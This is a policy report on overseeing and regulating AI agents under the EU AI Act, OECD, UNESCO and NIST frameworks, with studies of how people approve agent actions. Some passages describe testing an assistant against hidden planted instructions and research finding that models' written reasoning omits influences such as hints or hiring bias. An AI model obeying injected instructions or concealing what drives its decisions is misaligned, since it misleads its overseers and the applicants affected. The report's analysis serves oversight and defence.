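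Anthropic published these results in August to justify replacing manual approval with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. However, real users do not seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. The 97% is weak evidence by itself because most prompts concern harmless commands. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may often reject a plan as a matter of taste, but they have at least read it. This is another reason to ask a recruiter about the ranking rather than about each email.

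People without a software background were somewhat more careful in Yan's experiment, but still not reliable. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

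| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Referral by a model | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this after only ten prompts, so a good filter and a short queue do not guarantee good decisions.

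The third group did worst because its members rarely made decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The gap between this group and the one that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap with the second group did not. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, without random assignment.

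Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Most participants in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is harder to defend, yet about a third of those who had to approve every action allowed it. They spent around eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, the employer with fifty agents would need 22 hours of review a day instead of 83, but its reviewers would be making decisions like these.

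Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains. A prompt that stated the effect ("this will delete 312 files") would help the user decide whether to approve it.

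### When fewer referrals are safer

The share of harmful actions that an oversight arrangement stops is roughly *r × d*, where *r* is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer refuses. Requiring a reviewer to approve every action raises *r* to 100%, but it lowers *d* by exhausting the reviewer.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off and finds that referring more actions can make an agent less safe. In the paper's example, a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day produces a worse outcome than one that sends five. The result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, but the figures from Anthropic's testers suggest the same. If a fresh reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous actions and a tired one refuses 5%, selective review stops more of them than reviewing every action, as long as the software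 refers more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 30%, of the dangerous actions. The employer in the example should also divide its 200 daily referrals among several people, because one person would pass fifty prompts within half an hour.

Even so, 17% is a very poor rate. Suppose software recognises 89% of dangerous commands, but asks a person about each one instead of blocking it. If the person refuses 17% of those, the system stops only about 15% of dangerous commands. People would probably pay more attention to a prompt marked as suspicious than to a routine one, but the employer should still block clearly unacceptable actions outright and keep human approval for actions that need judgement, such as shortlisting.

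### Whether selective oversight satisfies Article 14

Mitchell and colleagues believe that the oversight of agents is becoming nominal. They argue that current products lead users to approve a stream of prompts, lose touch with the work and gradually lose the skill to judge it. Training can make this worse if developers treat careless approvals as feedback on what the agent should do. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a related legal objection, that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish for agents in practice. On this view, the employer could appoint a trained recruiter, install a stop button and record every approval without anyone really overseeing the agent.

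Others think that reviewing a well-chosen selection of actions can meet the requirement. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, pausing an agent for approval before high-risk actions directly implements Article 14, while sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that some human oversight should take place before the agent starts, because reacting to individual steps has structural limits. It maps its proposals to the abilities listed in Article 14(4) and considers the proposals compatible with the Act, but leaves open who should be responsible for this earlier stage.

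The wording of the Act favours selective oversight. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm each match by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. The legislators could have required a human check of every result for all systems, but they did so for only this kind. For all others, they required oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context. Software still cannot do all of the oversight, because Article 14(1) requires oversight "by natural persons". Anthropic's automated check could therefore choose what a recruiter sees, but could not replace the recruiter.

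The main danger of rules set in advance is that the people who write them may avoid deciding anything, as Yan's third group shows. The risk should be smaller for the recruitment agent, because the software company and a trained overseer would write its rules, and neither would be in a hurry. They could forbid the agent to send any rejection until a recruiter has approved the ranking, and the software around the model could enforce this.

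Selective oversight can therefore satisfy Article 14, but only if reviewers catch enough of the errors that reach them, since the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". The critics' evidence is strong enough that an employer should not assume that they do. To check, the employer could borrow the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally give its recruiters a test ranking of fictitious candidates, with an obviously qualified person near the bottom, and count how often they notice. If they usually miss the error, the employer can try the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, such as rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them regularly do the task without the agent. It could also give each recruiter fewer rankings to approve.

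## What the OECD, UNESCO and NIST principles ask of an agent

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The office assistant's provider can ignore it as long as the provider consistently excludes the uses in Annex III, and so can the makers of most coding, research and customer service agents. Outside the EU, most countries have no comparable law for any of these products. Companies there rely on other laws, contracts and voluntary principles.

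The best-known principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Their texts do not bind companies and were not written with office agents in mind.

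### The three texts

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles on 3 May 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. It also calls on "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, to apply the principles according to their roles. This includes organisations that only use an AI system.

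OECD Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, says people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Where "feasible and useful", they should receive plain information about the data, factors and logic behind a result. Anyone harmed by the result should be given enough information to challenge it.

Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. They should ensure traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that someone can analyse an output and answer questions about it. Since the OECD counts operation as part of the lifecycle, these decisions plausibly include the office assistant's choice to open a folder or send an email, as well as an engineer's choice of model. Until 2024, traceability came under the principle on robustness, security and safety. Its move to the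 accountability principle suggests that the records are meant to help hold someone responsible as well as to help engineers find faults.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. It too is voluntary. It addresses governments first, as lawmakers and as users of AI, but also gives ethical guidance to companies and individuals.

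UNESCO is firmer than the OECD about the role of humans. It says that it must always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. Where a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision.

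UNESCO also wants governments to introduce ethical impact assessments. These should identify an AI system's benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, workers, vulnerable people and the environment, and set out how to prevent and monitor harm. Governments should set a procedure for carrying them out, particularly for public authorities. The assessments should include outside review and be published where appropriate. If a system could threaten human rights, AI actors should test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary.

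NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is more of a working method. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has four functions:

- **Govern** sets up the organisation's policies, roles and culture for dealing with AI risk.
- **Map** establishes what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect.
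- **Measure** tests and monitors the risks.
- **Manage** decides what to do about them and carries out the decision.

NIST breaks these functions down into numbered outcomes, which it does not intend as a checklist. An organisation may choose among the outcomes and should revisit them as the system and its surroundings change.

NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* confirms that the framework is being revised, but NIST does not appear to have released a new version by early December 2026. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a vendor's guide, traces the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but left the framework's four functions alone. The current text's outcomes on workforce diversity and environmental impact are therefore the most likely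 to be removed.

### Transparent, traceable, accountable

The three bodies use the same words for somewhat different things.

| Word | OECD | UNESCO | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | People know they are dealing with AI and can understand and challenge a result | People can understand how the system works and obtain reasons for a decision | People who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs, suited to their role |
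| Traceable | AI actors can follow data, processes and decisions back from an output | Others can audit how the system works, especially when it may conflict with human rights | Not a separate characteristic; partly covered by transparency and documentation |
| Accountable | AI actors answer for the system according to their roles | Responsibility always rests with a person or legal entity | The organisation assigns roles, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk |

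The difference over transparency matters most for an agent. NIST explains that transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability can answer how the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. A record of the forty files the office assistant opened and the forty emails it sent would answer the first question, but the OECD would treat much of that record as traceability. A supplier who promises a "transparent" agent might therefore mean a full record of its actions or only a notice that the user is dealing with AI, so a buyer should ask for each by name.

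NIST says that accountability presupposes transparency, which seems right, but a system can be transparent without being accountable. A rejection email with a line at the bottom saying that AI wrote it is transparent in the OECD's sense, yet the candidate still doesn't know who made the decision or who could change it.

On accountability, NIST focuses mostly on whether somebody in the organisation has the authority and training to deal with a risk, while UNESCO's main concern is that an injured person can find someone responsible. An employer could satisfy NIST's idea of accountability with an internal organisation chart that applicants never see.

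### Later work on agents

The OECD's working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (13 February 2026) collects the features that existing definitions most often mention and compares them with the OECD's definition of an AI system. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post about the paper, the OECD distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", which people often use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods with little supervision.

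Under this usage, the recruitment agent is an AI agent, but the version its provider split into four smaller agents is agentic AI. The distinction is useful to engineers because agents that pass work to one another can also pass on mistakes. It would be a poor basis for legal duties, since a provider could change category by reorganising its software without applicants noticing any difference. The OECD does not propose using it that way. It leaves classifying agents by autonomy, scale of impact and similar criteria to later work, and calls for more evidence on how organisations use them.

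The paper clarifies terms but gives companies little to act on. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is more practical and is meant to help enterprises carry out the AI Principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational companies. It came out on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but considers it a useful resource.

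NIST deals more closely with the technology. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims for the initiative, which began in February 2026: industry-led standards and American leadership in the international bodies that write them, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the programme responds to problems of trust, authentication and safe integration with existing systems. General principles hardly address these problems. For example, an employer can accept principle 1.5 in full and still have no agreed way for its mail server to distinguish the office assistant from the manager.

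Most of NIST's later publications are drafts. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI across different uses. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, open for comment until 18 December.

The August draft is about "AI" and the November one is about "Agentic SI Systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies have used for AI in general since the autumn of 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI. *Super intelligence* (2017) is the new title of NIST's long-standing topic page on AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which launched the agent initiative,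 is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines "SI agents" as systems that interact with an environment and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal, which includes ordinary AI office assistants. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, so a European reader could easily misunderstand these documents. Unlike the OECD, the three agencies also use "agent" for a system made up of several sub-agents.

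UNESCO does not appear to have issued comparable guidance on agents. Its 2021 text applies to them because UNESCO deliberately avoided a fixed definition of AI and described systems whose abilities typically include reasoning, planning or control. But the text does not cover tool access or agents that delegate tasks to each other.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published more detailed guidance, the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks beforehand and limit what an agent can do, for example by restricting its tools and data. They should keep people meaningfully accountable and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action. They should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as testing it before use and confining it to approved services. They should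 also give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly.

Singapore's guidance is much closer than the OECD's principles to instructions that an engineer could follow. An employer told that "AI actors should be accountable" would not know where to begin, whereas "decide which actions need approval" is a specific task. Organisations still choose their own checkpoints under Singapore's guidance, so a careless employer could place them where they catch very little.

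### The office assistant under NIST's framework

Suppose a company wants to give all 300 of its staff the office assistant. The Act requires little of the company here beyond measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, so the company decides to follow NIST's framework. Its work under each of the framework's functions should leave evidence that an auditor, a customer or a court could later examine.

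| Function | Evidence it should yield |
|---|---|
| Govern | An entry in the company's inventory of AI systems; the name of the executive responsible; a written risk tolerance; a plan for retiring the assistant |
| Map | A statement of permitted and excluded uses; a list of tools with the control on each; an estimate of how likely and how serious each harm is |
| Measure | Test results, with the data and methods; a list of risks that nobody could measure; error figures from daily use |
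| Manage | A signed decision on whether to go ahead; the chosen response to each risk; a record of incidents and of whom the company told |

The hardest part of governing is setting the risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the company is ready to bear. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the company has to choose its own. Suppose its staff will send 1,000 emails a day to outside addresses through the assistant, or about 20,000 a month. Management accepts that one email a month may go to the wrong recipient. It does not accept the assistant permanently deleting a mailbox or making any decision about a job applicant.

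The company then maps how these harms could come about. The assistant can use email, a calendar, files and a web browser. The company notes what each tool can do and finds that the email connection allows permanent deletion, which nobody needs. NIST also wants organisations to anticipate uses beyond the intended ones. The mapping should therefore cover a manager who might use the assistant on a folder of job applications, even though the provider's terms exclude hiring. It should also cover people who never chose to use the assistant, such as a supplier whose confidential prices are in the mailbox.

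For the misdirected emails, measuring comes down to arithmetic. One mistake in 20,000 emails is a rate of 0.005%. If the assistant makes no mistakes in *n* independent test emails, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit once

(1 − 0.00005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 60,000

A pilot project would need three months of the whole company's outside mail to reach that number, and someone would have to check every message. If one test email went to the wrong recipient, the requirement would rise to about 95,000. The company, or more realistically the provider, can instead test the assistant automatically on an invented mailbox with known correct recipients. But NIST warns that results from a controlled setting may differ from those in real use, and invented mailboxes tend to be tidier than real ones. The company therefore also needs to count misdirected emails after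 the launch.

Other tests need fewer repetitions. The company can plant messages with hidden instructions to see whether the assistant obeys them. It can also plant folders of fake job applications to see whether the assistant stops. NIST recommends involving assessors who did not develop the system and recording any risk that the organisation cannot measure. One such risk might be that staff gradually stop reading what the assistant writes for them.

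In the last function, the company chooses a response to each risk. NIST's options include avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting it. The company avoids permanent deletion by removing the assistant's permission to do it. It mitigates the risk of misdirected mail by holding messages with attachments until the sender confirms the address, and transfers part of the remaining cost to an insurer. It accepts that the assistant will sometimes book a meeting at a bad time. It also authorises someone to switch the assistant off and has that person practise doing so.

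This is a lot of work for a product that mostly drafts emails, and a company of ten would reasonably do less. The framework lets organisations scale the work to their risks and resources, but this also allows a company of 300 to do as little as the company of ten.

### What the OECD and UNESCO texts add

A company could follow all of NIST's framework and still treat outsiders badly. The framework provides for feedback and appeals from affected people, but it is mainly about how an organisation controls its own risks. The OECD and UNESCO principles start from what the organisation owes to others.

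If the manager uses the assistant to shortlist applicants, a rejected candidate should be able to learn the main factors behind the result and challenge it, under OECD principle 1.3. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, a designated member of staff should also have the power to correct the decision. Both principles apply whether or not the product is high-risk, but the candidate's right to an explanation under the Act applies only if it is. The company should therefore keep the shortlist and the reasons for it, and put a contact address in the email.

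The OECD's principles are also stricter than the Act about excluded uses. Under the Act, a provider that clearly excludes hiring is largely not responsible for a customer who ignores the exclusion. Principle 1.2 says AI actors should have safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose", including unintentional misuse. A provider that took the principle seriously would back up its terms with a technical restriction on handling job applications.

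Principle 1.5 also encourages cooperation with suppliers and users, whatever the risk class. The provider of the office assistant could cite it when asking its email supplier about a missing message.

UNESCO's rule on final human determination would require a person to decide before the assistant does anything whose impact is hard to undo. That covers a job rejection or the deletion of a year's correspondence. It doesn't cover an emailed lunch invitation, which can't be recalled but has little impact even if misworded. The rule is stricter than the Act in one respect, because Article 14 lets the form of oversight depend on the circumstances even for high-risk systems.

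The ethical impact assessment makes the most difference to a public authority. A town hall that introduced the assistant would first have to decide whether AI was a suitable method. It would then consider the assistant's effects on residents and staff, invite outside review and, where appropriate, publish the result. NIST also tells organisations to consider alternatives that don't involve AI. But management can more easily slant an internal document in favour of a purchase it has already made than a document that residents can read.

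### Thresholds, sanctions and the force of principles

The obvious criticism of all three texts is that nobody can tell when an organisation has broken them. The OECD limits its principles with phrases such as "appropriate to the context" and refers to the state of the art four times. Referring to the state of the art is sensible for a mature technology, but it may require very little for agents because current methods of supervising them are poor. For example, most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that terms such as "accountability" in UNESCO's text remain open to interpretation, though it values the text as an ethical framework.

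NIST declines to set a risk tolerance, which has the same effect. An employer that tolerates a single misdirected email a month and another that tolerates a hundred can both document their choice, test against it and truthfully say they follow the framework.

*Mind The Gap* surveys eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the OECD's principles and NIST's framework, and argues more broadly that they share a structural failure to deal with how agents work. This criticism is partly fair, because none of the three original texts covers what happens when one agent delegates a task to another, or how an agent's permissions should shrink when it does. But NIST's framework does cover components from other companies, monitoring in use and shutting a system down, and the office assistant example shows that a willing company can apply these parts to an agent without much difficulty.

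The principles also carry no sanctions. A candidate cannot sue an employer for breaching OECD principle 1.3. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies come closest to providing a remedy, because governments that adhere to them must run contact points that take complaints about companies and offer mediation. These contact points cannot impose fines or order compensation.

Defenders reply that voluntary texts gain force when others adopt them. For example, the EU took its legal definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD, so wording that is not binding in the OECD text now determines which agents fall under the AI Act. However, duties are harder to adopt in this way than definitions.

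NIST is also working to speed up standard-setting. As part of that project, it released draft guidance and templates in July 2026 for the information that organisations publish about their AI. A template with a field for an agent's tools would be far easier to check than a promise of transparency. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early in NIST's agent initiative, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. Law firms earn money from such advice, but the prediction that the standards will have this influence is plausible.

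Bank supervision may already be moving that way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. It covers permitted uses, human control, accountability, suppliers and auditability, and includes risk tiers for agents. These subjects overlap heavily with NIST's, though the OCC may not have borrowed them, because banks have long had to manage the risks of their statistical models. The framework shows that a principle such as accountability can become something examiners ask banks to document.

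Contracts can do the same for an ordinary buyer. The company with 300 staff could make the provider promise an error rate below one in 20,000, notice of every model change, and a record of each tool call kept for a year. If the provider broke the promise, the company could claim damages or end the contract. Large customers can get such terms more easily than small ones. The job applicant and the supplier whose prices leaked are not parties to the contract and usually get nothing from it.

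In each of these cases, somebody else has to supply the number, inspector or penalty that the principles lack. Principles can therefore matter, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that they are not enough on their own.

Writing these frameworks into law can also cause problems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion to its framework, or with another recognised framework. This rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes. But if a framework lets each company set its own risk tolerance, a court may struggle to find that a company with a very lenient one did not comply. *Mind The Gap* warns of "safe harbours" for the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm. Legislators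 could reduce that danger by granting the defence only to companies that had set a specific limit beforehand, tested the agent against it and kept the results.

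## Transparency: what people are told about an agent

The AI Act makes part of the OECD's transparency principle binding, even for agents outside the high-risk class. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. From December 2027, two more duties will apply to high-risk systems. Article 13 entitles the business that uses an agent to instructions, and Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of a decision that affects them. A supplier who gets an agent's email, an HR department and a rejected applicant need different information, and an agent can be transparent to one of them while the others learn almost nothing.

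### The person who meets the agent

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four conditions for the duty in Article 50(1). There must be an AI system, it must be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate directly, and the other party must be a natural person. An agent that sends emails and reads the replies meets all four.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) states that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot know in advance whom the agent will meet, as is often the case, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls this a "decisively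 agentic reading" of the Act's transparency article. Commenting on an earlier draft of the guidelines, Conventus Law saw a shift from requiring disclosure where interaction is certain to requiring it where interaction is plausible.

The duty to name the person behind the agent is open to challenge. Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved the text on 20 July and now says on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) that it has adopted the guidelines, which are available there in translation. A court could still hold that the Commission read too much into the article. The Commission is right in substance, because someone who receives an order from an agent needs to know who will pay.

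Suppose the manager tells the office assistant to negotiate a lower price for forty chairs. The assistant writes to a supplier who has never heard of the product and never agreed to deal with it. The European Commission considers an AI label at the top of an email a suitable notice. On the telephone, the assistant would have to say at the start that it is an AI system, because a distinctive tone is not enough by itself. It must also disclose this whenever the supplier asks or seems confused about it. Signing off as "Anna, assistant to the purchasing manager" would not be enough, because the Commission considers the word "assistant" too ambiguous. A sentence in the provider's terms of service would not be enough either, because the supplier has no reason to read them.

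The supplier then knows that an AI assistant is writing and for whom. But Article 50 does not entitle the supplier to a human negotiator, or require disclosure of whether the assistant may conclude a contract or how much it may spend. The EU's digital identity wallets would help the supplier considerably, but the Commission mentions them only as an example of how to verify an agent's identity and authorisations.

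No notice is necessary if the manager properly reviews the assistant's draft and sends it as the main correspondent, but the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty. A manager who glances at a draft for two seconds and clicks "send" falls between these cases. Anthropic's figures showed that users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Because the provider cannot tell how carefully anyone reads, it is safer to label every message the assistant sends through a tool call.

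The label should also be hard to switch off. Article 50(1) binds the provider, so a company that deletes the label does not itself breach that paragraph, though it may breach consumer law if it misleads customers. If the agent speaks in a realistic human voice, the company may have a separate duty under Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose deep fakes. The Commission reads that term to include realistic artificial personas and voices.

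Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The manager who uses the office assistant every day may therefore not need to be told that it is AI, but the supplier needs to be told on first contact.

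Website owners get much less information about agents. Article 50(1) doesn't cover messages that only another machine will process, so an agent that fills in an online form may not have to identify itself if no person is likely to handle the submission. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that six of the thirty agents studied used browser identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome user. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

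### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as such. The duty covers an agent's output if people will perceive it. According to the European Commission, it does not cover the agent's intermediate reasoning, its browser actions, source code or messages between agents. A contract also needs no mark if the agent only corrects its spelling, but a summary of the contract must be marked.

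Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote a voluntary code on how to do this. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for marking most content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text in an email or chat cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, because current methods cannot reliably watermark it.

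The code has no measures specific to agents, but its exemption for short text is important for them because the threshold of 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words, longer than most rejection emails or meeting requests. Recipients may also be unable to check an agent's longer messages, because providers may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists and regulators, as long as the results remain unreliable. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so until then someone with a suspicious text may have to guess which company's detector to try.

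More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August, EUbusiness reported. The Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate for showing compliance with the marking and labelling rules. The code does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, so for most of an agent's correspondence the visible notice is the only safeguard, and providers have to design it without a code to follow.

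### The business that uses the agent

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state what the system is for, how accurate it is, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it performs for particular groups of people and help the deployer interpret its output. The instructions must also cover oversight measures, planned changes and the handling of logs.

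The recruitment agent's instructions should therefore tell the employer that the agent reads scanned CVs less reliably, how its results differ between men and women, and what being ranked seventh means. Because a new tool can make old test results unreliable, the instructions should also say which tools and settings each accuracy figure covers.

The buyer of the office assistant has no right to any of this, because Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems. Such a buyer relies largely on what developers choose to publish. The best evidence on what they publish comes from Staufer and colleagues, who selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for automating office work. For each agent, they looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, websites and demonstrations, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. A second author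 reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct theirs.

| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent | No public information for 135 of 240 |
| A system card (a developer's safety report) about the agent itself | 4 of 30 agents |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | None disclosed for 25 of 30 |
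| Testing by outsiders | Documented for 3 of 30; no information for 23 |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | No documented practice for 21 of 30 |
| Watermarks on generated media | Supported by 3 of 30 |

The shortage of system cards is serious even though many developers build on a model whose maker has published safety tests, because those tests usually cover the model without the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Developers were somewhat more willing to publish results on capability benchmarks, which were available for nine agents.

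These counts measure what companies publish, not how safe their agents are. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments. Large customers may also receive test results under confidentiality agreements, which could partly explain why safety information was missing more often for business platforms (66% of items) than for chat assistants (44%). A small firm choosing an office assistant is unlikely to get such an agreement, so the public record fairly reflects what it can find out.

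The disclosure figure predates Article 50, so it shows how much the 21 developers had to change by August, not that they are breaking the law. Business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people about the AI, which a provider selling a finished agent in the EU can no longer do. But a customer that uses a platform to build its own agent may itself be the provider, in which case the duty falls on the customer.

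In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found ample information about agents' capabilities but little about their safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so comparing them cannot show a precise trend. No later edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the effect of the August rules remains unmeasured.

### The person about whom a decision is made

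Under Article 86, a rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission allows the employer to combine its notice that it uses a high-risk system with the Article 50 notice.

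An agent's decisions are hard to explain because a mistake in an early step may not be visible in the final result. Suppose the recruitment agent misses the second page of a scanned CV and records three years' experience instead of eight. It compares that figure with the job description and ranks the candidate seventeenth. The recruiter approves the top five, and the employer tells the candidate that others had more experience. This explanation is consistent with the ranking but wrong, because both rely on the misread CV. If the employer had mentioned the figure of three years, the candidate could have corrected it.

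A useful explanation therefore has to include the facts the agent relied on, which the employer can supply only if the agent's logs preserve them. Even then, a ranking depends on the CVs of 39 other people, which the employer cannot hand over. It also depends partly on chance, so an honest employer would have to tell a borderline candidate that the same CV might have succeeded on another run.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and ten of the agents in the 2025 index show it in detail. This text can omit what influenced the answer, so an employer who forwards it to a candidate may be giving an incomplete explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a particular option was correct. When the hint changed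 the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Both models are now old, and exam questions with planted hints are unlike office work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a more similar task, having models screen job candidates. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could also infer such characteristics from clues like the college a candidate attended, and the resulting bias did not show in their written reasoning.

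However, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that written reasoning is more revealing when a model needs it to complete a difficult task. For example, a model that must write out a long calculation has trouble hiding it. But a model can prefer one kind of candidate without any calculation, so its written reasoning can easily omit the kind of influence an applicant most wants to know about.

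The employer should therefore treat the written reasoning as a clue and check it against the agent's behaviour. The employer can change one fact in the CV, such as the years of experience, and run the ranking twenty times with each version. If the candidate reaches the shortlist twice with three years and fourteen times with eight, experience clearly affected the ranking, whatever the agent wrote. Every run must use the same model version and the same competing applications. Few employers could set this up themselves, but the software company could build the test into the product.

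### Ignored notices and guarded details

People stop noticing warnings they see everywhere. The European Commission acknowledges this "banner blindness" and considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. It expects reminders where the risk is greater, such as when a system handles complaints, gives financial advice or talks to children. If half of all business email eventually carries an AI label, many recipients will ignore it. The label would still help someone with a reason to look, such as a supplier disputing what an agent agreed to.

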